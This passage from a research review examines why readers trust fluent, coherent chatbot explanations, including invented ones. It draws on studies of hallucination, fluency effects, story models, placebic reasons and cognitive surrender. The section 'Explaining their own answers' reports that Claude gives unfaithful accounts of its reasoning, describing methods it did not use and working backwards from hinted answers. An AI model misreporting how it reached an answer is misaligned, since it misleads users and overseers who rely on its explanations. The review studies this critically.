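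The 26.8% figure overstates how well the models did, because a rule can fit five random numbers by accident and still count as acceptable. When o3 judged its own 100 answers about random series, it accepted only 52. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude from this that o3 gave rules it recognised as wrong, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The judging instructions told o3 how each series had been generated, which it didn't know when it wrote the rules, so it may have recognised the errors only afterwards.

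Their study had no human participants, so it couldn't establish whether models do this more than people. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks, using 100 people for each task. In one task, participants read 26 statements about one community and 13 about another, then chose a teammate from either. In each set, 69% of the statements described good behaviour. Another task used the same design, but participants chose between two companies to invest in. In the last, participants read two ambiguous stories, one about a burst of emails and a promotion decision and the other about business owners' visits and price rises. They rated how connected the events were from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

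| Measure | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the community with fewer statements | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the company with fewer statements | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated connection between events | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models generally see more illusory patterns than people. The two choice tasks support this only weakly, because preferring the larger community isn't clearly a mistake. Someone with no prior opinion can be more confident that a community is good after 26 mostly favourable reports than after 13. A hundred answers from one model are also less varied than answers from a hundred people, so a slight preference can look extreme. Mai and colleagues partly answer the first objection with a further test of four models. The models usually still chose the larger community when its record was worse, but the records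 differed by only two or three percentage points.

The stories are better evidence, and closer to the subject of invented structures, because participants had to decide whether a hidden cause linked real events. The models did respond to evidence. When the order of events counted against a connection, the four models in the further test gave ratings of about 2.6. But GPT-5.2 rated the ambiguous stories 6.24, close to the 6.98 it gave stories with direct proof. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average rating, but it stayed 11% above the human average. One model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, gave lower ratings than people did even without being asked to reason this way.

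### Explaining their own answers

Language models sometimes describe reasoning they did not do. Anthropic's researchers could check whether Claude's explanation of a sum was faithful, meaning that it described the process that actually produced the answer, because they had traced part of that process. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path in its computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

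Anthropic proposes that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. So when asked for its method, it gives the kind of account a person would give. That account is a good reason to believe that 36 and 59 make 95, and a child could learn arithmetic from it. It is false only as a description of what Claude did, and the correct answer gives readers no reason to suspect that.

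Claude's explanations were worse on harder problems. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. If the question included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and gave steps that would lead to it. A reader who checks these steps may find that they follow from one another, because Claude produced them to reach the hinted answer. However, the evidence comes from simple problems and one model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short questions. Finding no trace of a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than the addition example, where the researchers found a different process.

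Healthy people, too, often give plausible reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with how they chose, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in a 1977 paper cited in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026). Chacón Sartori's own experiments examine models' explanations of why their actions work. In one, a model tried to make programs run faster by changing the settings of a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a processor. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but the cause it gave matched the measurements only 41% of the time. With one program, it claimed that its changes would reduce cache misses, which happen when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%.

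A programmer who saw the improvement would have had good reason to believe the explanation. Tinted glasses for bixonimania present the same problem, because eyelids that clear up by themselves seem to confirm the diagnosis. In a second experiment, the model adjusted the training of a neural network and had direct information about its progress. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, although only 60% of its changes helped. Chacón Sartori suggests that models fall back on familiar explanations when they can't observe the cause. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because the two tasks also differed in other ways and he puts the uncertainty in his figures for explanations at 10 to 15 percentage points.

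### How far newer models have improved

Kalai and colleagues write that language models invent things much less than the early models did. The largest recent test of whether models recognise nonexistent things supports this. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026), Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 names of bacteria, including plausible Latin ones such as *Solispira lumina* and mixtures of real and invented parts such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*. They asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, how much was known about each species, and told them to answer "NA" if the name wasn't real.

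Overall, 33.6% of the replies treated an invented species as real, but the rate varied widely between models. The small model Llama 3.2 3B did so for 92% of the names, GPT-5 for 2.5%, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller relative of GPT-5, for 0.5%. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model makes this mistake. The best models of 2025 had almost stopped making it, at least when the question included a warning that a name might be fake and asked only for a rating. Münch and colleagues didn't ask for descriptions of the bacteria in this test, so a model that failed had treated an invented species as real but hadn't necessarily made up anything about it.

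The results are less reassuring for ordinary questions, which seldom come with a warning. GPT-5 was also the model behind ChatGPT's "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Without the check, it gave wrong answers to 44% of the factual questions in Kalai and colleagues' test. Those questions were deliberately difficult, and most people ask easier ones. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so the results may overstate how often the best models of late 2026 invent things.

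## The view that readers take ease and coherence for truth

People can seldom check an explanation of something unfamiliar against the thing itself. Some researchers think that readers instead judge the explanation by how easily it reads and how well its parts fit together. A human writer usually needs some knowledge of a subject to write about it smoothly and consistently, but a language model can do so even when the subject doesn't exist. A reader who relies on ease and coherence could therefore believe in an imaginary retry queue as readily as in a real one.

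The psychologist Norbert Schwarz describes five questions people consider when they judge a claim: whether it fits what they know, whether it is consistent, whether evidence supports it, whether other people accept it, and whether its source is credible. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (2018), he argues that people can answer each question slowly, by thinking about the details, or quickly, by noticing how easily they took the claim in. Someone wondering whether doctors generally accept that blue light harms the skin could try to remember which doctors have said so, or just notice that the idea sounds familiar. When a text reads smoothly, the quick method gives a favourable answer to all five questions.

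### Easy to read, easy to believe

How easy a message is to take in depends on many things besides its content. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list the contrast between letters and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Experimenters can change any of these without changing the words, to test whether ease alone makes people more likely to believe a message.

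Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied how easy statements were to read by changing the colour of the letters. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones, and asked whether each was true. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about half the time, and the easier-to-read ones significantly more often.

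Faint letters therefore don't seem to have made the students suspicious. It looks as if they were guessing, and clear letters made them guess "true" more often. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

Repetition has a much larger effect. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before. Researchers now call this the illusory truth effect. One of their statements, cited by Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), was that in Malaya the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail with him. When Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled the research in 2010, they found an average effect of about half a standard deviation.

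The usual explanation is that people find a statement easier to read the second time and mistake this ease for a sign that it is true. But repetition can also give people a reason to believe a statement, because they may vaguely remember reading about Malayan prisons and assume it was in a reliable book. Printing a statement about Chilean geography in blue gives them no such reason, so the colour experiment is better evidence that ease itself matters, although its effect was much smaller.

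Style can have a similar influence. People find "woes unite foes" a more accurate saying than "woes unite enemies", and they are more inclined to believe statements in concrete language than in abstract language. In a 2009 review, the psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that all these kinds of ease feel much alike and influence judgment in similar ways. If so, a chatbot's tidy paragraphs should affect readers much as clear print or a rhyme does. However, most of this research used single sentences about trivia, and a whole explanation gives readers far more information to judge by.

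People also don't always treat ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that repeated statements seemed more likely to be true when people judged truth, and more likely to be fake when they judged fakeness. This fits the idea that people learn from experience what familiar statements tend to be like, and apply whichever lesson suits the question. So a reader who already suspects a chatbot of inventing things might take a familiar-sounding claim as further evidence of it.

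A reader's opinion of the source can also outweigh a weak cue. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, some statements came with a picture that gave no evidence for them but probably made them easier to take in. Participants were told that a statement came from an expert or a layperson, or were told nothing about its source. The source affected how true they judged the statements to be, but the pictures did not. Later experiments added repetition, which made statements more believable regardless of source. A chatbot's reputation may therefore matter more than how polished its prose is, at least when differences in polish are slight.

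### When ease is a reliable sign

Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (2010) that trusting ease can be sensible, using the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In much of ordinary life, people hear true statements repeated more often than false ones, because a street name or a train time has one correct version and many possible wrong ones. A statement that feels familiar is then more likely to be true than one that doesn't.

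Reber and Unkelbach based their analysis on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. For a statement that is easy to read, the rule can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{easy})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{false})}$$

The left side gives the odds that an easy statement is true. The right side gives the odds before the reader noticed how easy it was, multiplied by how much more often true statements are easy to read than false ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of what a person reads is true, and that 80% of true statements are easy to read but only 40% of false ones are. The last fraction is then two, so the odds are two to one, and an easy statement has a two-in-three chance of being true.

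If the person reads only answers from a chatbot that writes equally well about everything, the last fraction falls to one, and ease is no longer evidence of truth. The habit of judging truth by ease stops working, even though the person has done nothing differently. It may still be reasonable to believe the chatbot if nine in ten of its answers are right, but its smooth prose is no further reason to believe it.

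Ease of reading can reflect a reader's knowledge as well as the writing style, but this link to truth is also weak for invented things. People find correct sums easier to read than incorrect ones. The difference depends on whether they believe a sum is correct, even if they are mistaken. Someone who has never heard of bixonimania has no such belief about it, so the ease of reading about it reflects little more than the writing.

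It is doubtful that readers would examine a smooth explanation properly if it were harder to read. In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported that students avoided more of the traps in a short set of trick problems when the font was hard to read. But in 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined 17 studies of this effect, with more than 7,000 participants in all, and found no benefit. Their result concerns how well people solve problems, so it doesn't undermine the illusory truth effect, which many other experiments have reproduced.

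### Parts that fit together

Coherence may itself make a text feel easier. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, Sascha Topolinski and colleagues recorded people's facial muscle activity as they read sets of three words. In some sets the words were related ("salt", "deep" and "foam" all relate to the sea), and in others they were not. When the words were related, the muscle used in smiling became more active and the one used in frowning relaxed. An explanation is far more complicated than three words, but the result suggests that people can get a pleasant feeling from things that fit together, which they might then mistake for a sign of truth.

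Research on juries provides stronger evidence that coherence affects what people believe. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened, rather than weighing each piece separately and adding up the results. According to their story model, jurors also learn what the possible verdicts mean and choose the one that best matches their story. They are more confident in a story that covers more of the evidence, is consistent and plausible, has no important gaps, and has no good rival.

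In a 1988 study, Pennington and Hastie tested this on students who listened to a recorded summary of the evidence in a murder trial. All the students heard the same evidence, but in different orders. Story order followed the sequence of the original events. Witness order grouped the evidence by the person who gave it, as in a real trial, so the listener had to piece the events together. The experimenters varied the order separately for the prosecution and the defence.

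| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Students who chose "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The share of guilty verdicts differed by 47 percentage points depending on which side had the easier story, although the facts were identical. A verdict is also closer to a belief about what happened than a credibility rating is. But the experiment can't separate coherence from ease, because evidence in story order also takes less work to understand, and some students may have been responding to that ease.

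In the two middle rows, both sides had their evidence in the same order, and the verdicts were much alike. A well-ordered story therefore lost most of its advantage when the other side's story was equally well ordered. This matters for chatbots because someone who asks why a report is late normally gets only one story. The sales-report employee heard about a retry queue, and nobody offered the competing story that the script skips any report that fails.

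Readers can also persuade themselves by working on an explanation. In a 1991 review, the psychologist Derek Koehler examined experiments in which people had to explain or imagine a particular outcome and then say how likely it was. In one, before the 1976 American presidential election, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning, though they had learned nothing new about either candidate.

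Koehler's explanation is that people have to treat a hypothesis as true for a while to explain it. Meanwhile, they notice facts that fit it and interpret unclear facts in its favour, and they don't fully return to their earlier view afterwards. The effect gets weaker when people also explain a different outcome. The employee who works out why the queue would be slow on a busy night does something similar. However, Koehler's review covers explanations people produce themselves, and reading a finished one may involve less of this work. Whether longer explanations make people more confident is a separate question that would need experiments with AI answers.

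### Why more detail should lower belief

An explanation with many details makes many claims, and each is another chance to be wrong. If ten claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The probability that every claim is true falls quickly as claims are added, so a reader who is nearly sure of each sentence should still expect at least one error about 40% of the time.

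| Independent claims, each 95% likely | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

The claims in a real explanation are rarely independent. If there is a retry queue, it very probably holds failed reports, so adding the second claim to the first makes the explanation only slightly less likely to be true. The whole explanation is therefore more likely than the table suggests, but it can never be more likely than its least likely claim. An employee who thinks there is a 70% chance that the queue exists should give the chatbot's whole answer at most a 70% chance of being true, however neatly the rest follows.

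People often judge a detailed claim more probable than a simpler claim it contains, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known demonstration, published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked people which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The added detail fit the description of Linda but made the claim less likely to be true.

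Critics object that the question may mislead people, because someone who sees the two options together could reasonably take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman reported another experiment that mostly avoids this problem. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A different group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

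Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could compare the wording. The invasion seems to have made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a cause. Chatbots' explanations do the same with invented structures. "Your report is late because the scheduler has moved it to the retry queue" adds claims to "your report is late", and the added claims are false.

Listeners who trust a detailed account aren't necessarily committing the conjunction fallacy, since they may be judging the speaker as well as the story. Detail lowers the probability that an account is entirely true, but it can raise the probability that the speaker knows the subject. A colleague who can say that the queue takes the oldest report first has probably seen the code. Likewise, the fake paper's figure of one bixonimania case in 90,000 people suggests that somebody had counted. But a language model can write smoothly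 about anything, and it can supply an order for a queue that doesn't exist as easily as for one that does.

### Fluent chatbots with wrong answers

Most of the experiments above are older than chatbots. In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested chatbots' style directly. Fans who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings* rated chatbots that answered either fluently or curtly, with or without errors. The university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

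The quiz is the clever part of the design. Ordinary users might have rated a faulty chatbot highly only because they didn't know the right answers. The fans could have noticed the errors, but the chatbot's eloquence still made up for them.

But the result doesn't show that the fans overlooked the errors. The two chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, so their ratings could have come out equal because the errors lowered a chatbot's rating about as much as the eloquence raised it. Rating a chatbot as credible also doesn't mean believing what it wrote. A fan could catch a mistake about Gandalf, still think the chatbot was pretty good, and remain just as sure of what happens in the book. On an unfamiliar subject, eloquence might outweigh errors, because readers can't mark a chatbot down for errors they don't notice.

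Good writing doesn't always win trust. In an online experiment, participants found text from a language model clearer and more engaging than text by people, but no more competent or trustworthy. The eloquent and curt chatbots may have differed more than two ordinary pieces of prose do, which would fit the weak effects of pictures and coloured letters. Other features of style could matter too. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people put more trust in more conversational chatbots, even when the chatbots are wrong.

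People whose job is to look for errors can have difficulty separating form from content. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators assess answers from several anonymous chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators used detailed rating scales and checklists for criteria such as correctness, relevance, consistency and support from sources, but they often confused these criteria. They could therefore credit an answer as correct because it read consistently, as the view predicts.

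Oliveira and colleagues also found that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and let well-written wrong answers pass. The increase is hard to interpret because the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating instruments in every round. The denser tasks may have worn the evaluators down, the new instruments may have encouraged quicker judgments, or the evaluators may have tired of the work. The study provides stronger evidence that people mix up the criteria than that any particular kind of task causes this.

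Researchers who use language models to play the people in simulated towns and economies face a related danger. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) list a "Fluency Fallacy" among the weaknesses of those who evaluate such simulations. They warn that a simulated person who talks believably may not make decisions the way real people do, in which case the simulation can fail when researchers use it to predict what would happen under different conditions. The employee's picture of the retry queue would fail in the same way if the company changed its database. Their article is a review and doesn't measure how often evaluators make this mistake.

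Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, and his colleagues have proposed the name "epistemia" for the general problem. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), he defines it as a situation in which an observer can't tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge. He compares a chatbot to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations would sound right, and patients who didn't know the doctor's history would have no reason to worry. He thinks people make this mistake because they are primed to trust fluent language.

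His team's experiments are mostly about what the models do. In one, 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and gave their reasons. The ratings were often similar, but people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience, whereas the models' reasons reflected patterns in language. This result supports the claim that similar judgments can come from different processes. The experiment didn't test whether readers would mistake one process for the other, or whether fluency would cause the mistake.

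Epistemia is also broader than belief in invented structures. A patient who takes a chatbot's correct diagnosis for the judgment of something that understands medicine would have epistemia without believing in a disease that doesn't exist. Quattrociocchi adds that a model cannot know when it is hallucinating. That is too strong, given that Anthropic found a signal for familiar names inside Claude. But readers don't see that signal, so they could still mistake a fluent invention for knowledge.

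### The feeling of clarity

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests that a clear explanation might do more harm than a single false statement because people stop investigating once a subject seems to make sense. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some way to decide when they have thought about a subject enough, and a feeling of clarity is a convenient one. Ylikoski says that people use the sense of understanding in the same way.

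Nguyen worries that someone can produce the feeling of clarity on purpose. He compares this to food. A taste for sugar helped people find nourishing food when sweet things were scarce, but companies can now make products that satisfy that taste without nourishing anyone. In the same way, someone who wants to mislead people can offer them a system of ideas designed to feel clear. People who accept it will be slow to find its faults because it feels so clear that they see no need to look.

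One of his examples is the conspiracy theory, which explains a confusing world through the actions of a few hidden people. Its followers can easily explain new events in the same terms, so they feel that their ability to understand is growing. His other example is the use of simple scores by large institutions. A grade average reduces years of varied work to one number that is easy to compare and to use in justifying decisions, and people may stop asking what it leaves out.

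An invented structure in a chatbot's answer can offer some of the same satisfaction. Once employees believe in the nonexistent retry queue, they can use it to explain why yesterday's report was late, why large reports cause trouble and why things improve overnight. Each explanation seems to confirm that they understand the program. Nguyen wasn't writing about language models, and his examples mostly involve people or institutions that benefit from the confusion. But a chatbot can create this kind of false belief without its developers intending it, because training on human approval can favour explanations that feel clear.

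Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that feel too satisfying, much as a careful eater is suspicious of food that is too delicious. But true explanations can feel satisfying too, and a reader who distrusted every clear one would reject good textbooks. His argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how strongly clarity affects ordinary readers. To test that, researchers would have to measure whether people stop checking sooner when an explanation feels clearer. Ratings of a chatbot's credibility don't measure this, since a person may think highly of a chatbot and still look something up.

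## The view that people stop judging once an answer is on offer

Nguyen thinks people stop investigating when an explanation feels clear. Another view is that the quality of the explanation matters little, because people stop thinking for themselves as soon as they have an answer. If so, the employee whose report is late would have accepted "it's in the retry queue" just as readily without the details about the database, or with details that made no sense.

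Long before chatbots, researchers saw signs of this among people who worked with automated equipment. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems that the aid doesn't report, and to follow wrong recommendations despite having evidence against them. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people were less prone to this bias when they had to answer for their own accuracy.

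### Reasons that say nothing

The idea that an empty explanation can work as well as a real one comes from an experiment with a copying machine at the City University of New York, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use the machine and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a rush", and others heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone using the machine. The researchers called this last reason "placebic" information, by analogy with a placebo. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

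| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script in which someone asks a favour, gives a reason and the other person agrees. When the favour was large, people paid attention to the reason, and an empty one worked no better than giving no reason at all.

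The groups who heard small requests had only 15 or 16 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% amounts to five people. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, found that people listened to the reason. In its first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick.

Software can give empty reasons too. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, had 30 people use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Nobody in the group without explanations chose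 the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Eight of the ten people with empty explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those with real explanations and two of those with none.

These groups were even smaller than Langer's, and the explanations weren't completely empty. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, because the algorithm had calculated it. Although that reason is worthless, the promise has some value, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

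In a larger experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested what people learn from empty explanations. The 189 participants had to work out the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also got explanations with useful information about how to choose, another got explanations that added nothing, and the rest got none. They all then worked on ten new cases without help. People found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but those given useful ones made smaller errors on the new cases than those given empty ones. People given empty explanations did not do significantly better than those given none.

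People can therefore be content with an explanation that teaches them nothing, which supports the view. But the content of the explanations still affected what participants learned. A chatbot's account of an invented retry queue is full of information, all of it false, and a reader might learn it just as these participants learned the real rules.

Other results on empty explanations are mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite two earlier experiments. In one, empty explanations made people agree more often with an AI system. In the other, they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

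An answer may influence people even without an explanation. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 people rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), before and after seeing the verdict of a supposed AI fact-checker. The verdict was wrong half the time. Some people saw only the verdict, some also saw a plausible argument written by ChatGPT, and some also saw a bad argument, such as a point about cats when the claim was about humans. Even when people saw only the verdict, more than half moved their ratings towards it. The type of advice mattered too, but often less than getting any advice at all.

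This is good evidence that an answer without an explanation can change people's minds, but not that it stops them from thinking. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 after hearing a second opinion may have weighed it sensibly. The kind of explanation can also matter more than this result suggests. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), it affected how often people trusted wrong answers.

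### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which people give a tool part of a task but keep control of the reasoning, as when they use a calculator for the sums in a tax return.

They tested 1,372 people in three experiments based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

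In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such problems, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot built into the survey. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. People consulted it on just over half the problems. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

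| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 46% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the right answer | 71% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the wrong answer | 32% |

People who had the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for those without it. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot had been wrong more often.

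In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per problem lowered scores with or without the chatbot's help. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious of the chatbot. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73% of the time.

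That figure probably overstates how often people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to think of by themselves, and even those without a chatbot got more than half the problems wrong. Someone who already believed the ball cost ten cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes the many problems on which people never consulted the chatbot.

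Shaw and Nave also inferred surrender from people's answers, without observing how carefully they had read the advice. A person who studied the rationale and found it convincing would look the same as one who ignored the rationale and accepted the answer. Every AI answer came with a rationale, so the experiments can't show whether people would have followed a bare answer as often.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the idea outside the laboratory. Students who had generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge. The paper attributes the loss to cognitive surrender, because calculators and search engines had saved time without the same decline. But students who practise less would probably learn less even if they read an AI's answers carefully.

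### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A wrong answer is weak evidence that someone has stopped judging, because people can think carefully and still be wrong. Saying "I don't know" is better evidence that they have judged, since it usually means they have considered how much they know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people gave that answer in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

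Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, did so almost every time. Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams* is a cat, but the model identified it on different occasions as a capuchin monkey, a falcon and a dove.

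Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and statements like "I don't know" as suspended judgment, and counted even a hesitant guess like "green?" as an answer. In Study 1a, people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of questions, and people who could consult the model did so on 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with three of its recorded answers to each question, shown at random. The gap widened to 44% without AI and 3% with it.

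The later experiments used the same recorded answers and added a financial incentive. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. In Study 3, the researchers reminded them of this before every question. In Study 4, the researchers also displayed the AI's answer beside each question automatically, much as a search engine puts an AI summary above its results.

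| Study | Paid for accuracy | Suspended judgment, without AI | Suspended judgment, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among unpaid participants in Study 4, the share of questions answered wrongly, meaning neither correctly nor with "I don't know", rose from 38% to 92%. With the advice, wrong answers replaced many right ones as well as most of the "I don't know"s. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, because the researchers accepted "a cat" for the pet and "green" for the turtle, but people gave up even these guesses for more specific, wrong answers.

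Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%, about as badly as if they had copied its answer every time. Of the AI's 18 recorded answers, one, a green turtle, is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, and another, a white football kit with blue trim, is partly right, so copying all of them would have scored between 6% and 11%.

They were also far more confident. In Study 2, the only one of the five that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at an average of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Asking for these ratings may have encouraged people to guess, which could be why so few suspended judgment in that study even without AI.

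Payment made people more careful. In Study 2, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in Study 3, on 4.5 instead of 5.3. People with access to AI also gave more correct answers when playing for money. In Studies 3 and 4, payment didn't improve the scores of people without AI, so it probably helped the others by making them ignore bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI had affected people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to use it.

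However, payment restored little of people's willingness to say "I don't know". The researchers had predicted that paying people would make them suspend judgment more often, and that having AI available would weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did, but even when paid, participants with AI suspended judgment on at most 8% of questions. Going by the figures in the table, paid participants in Study 4 lost about six cents a question with AI advice and less than one cent without it.

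They may still have been using their judgment. Under this payment rule, it makes sense to answer when you are more than 50% sure of being right. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 74 in their answers, so answering made sense for most of them if they really were that sure. Their mistake was to trust the advice so much. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit once they had an answer, or noticed their own doubts less because the advice was so fluent. All the advice was fluent and came from an AI, so the experiments can't separate these explanations.

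### A sensible habit in the wrong place

The researchers chose questions that a weak model would get wrong. In July 2026 they asked stronger models the same six questions, and by their own list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT and Gemini each got five right. Claude got at least three right, and declined to settle on one animal for the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix* because the design changes from book to book. None of the three correctly identified the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

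A person who copied ChatGPT's answers would therefore have scored 83%, about three times as much as the participants without AI. People who use good chatbots every day may have learned to rely on them for such questions and done the same in an experiment where it failed. Checking also takes time, which is hard to justify for a film detail in a survey that paid £0.30. In Study 4, participants might have assumed that the researchers provided the advice to help them. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since a system can be better at a task than the person using it.

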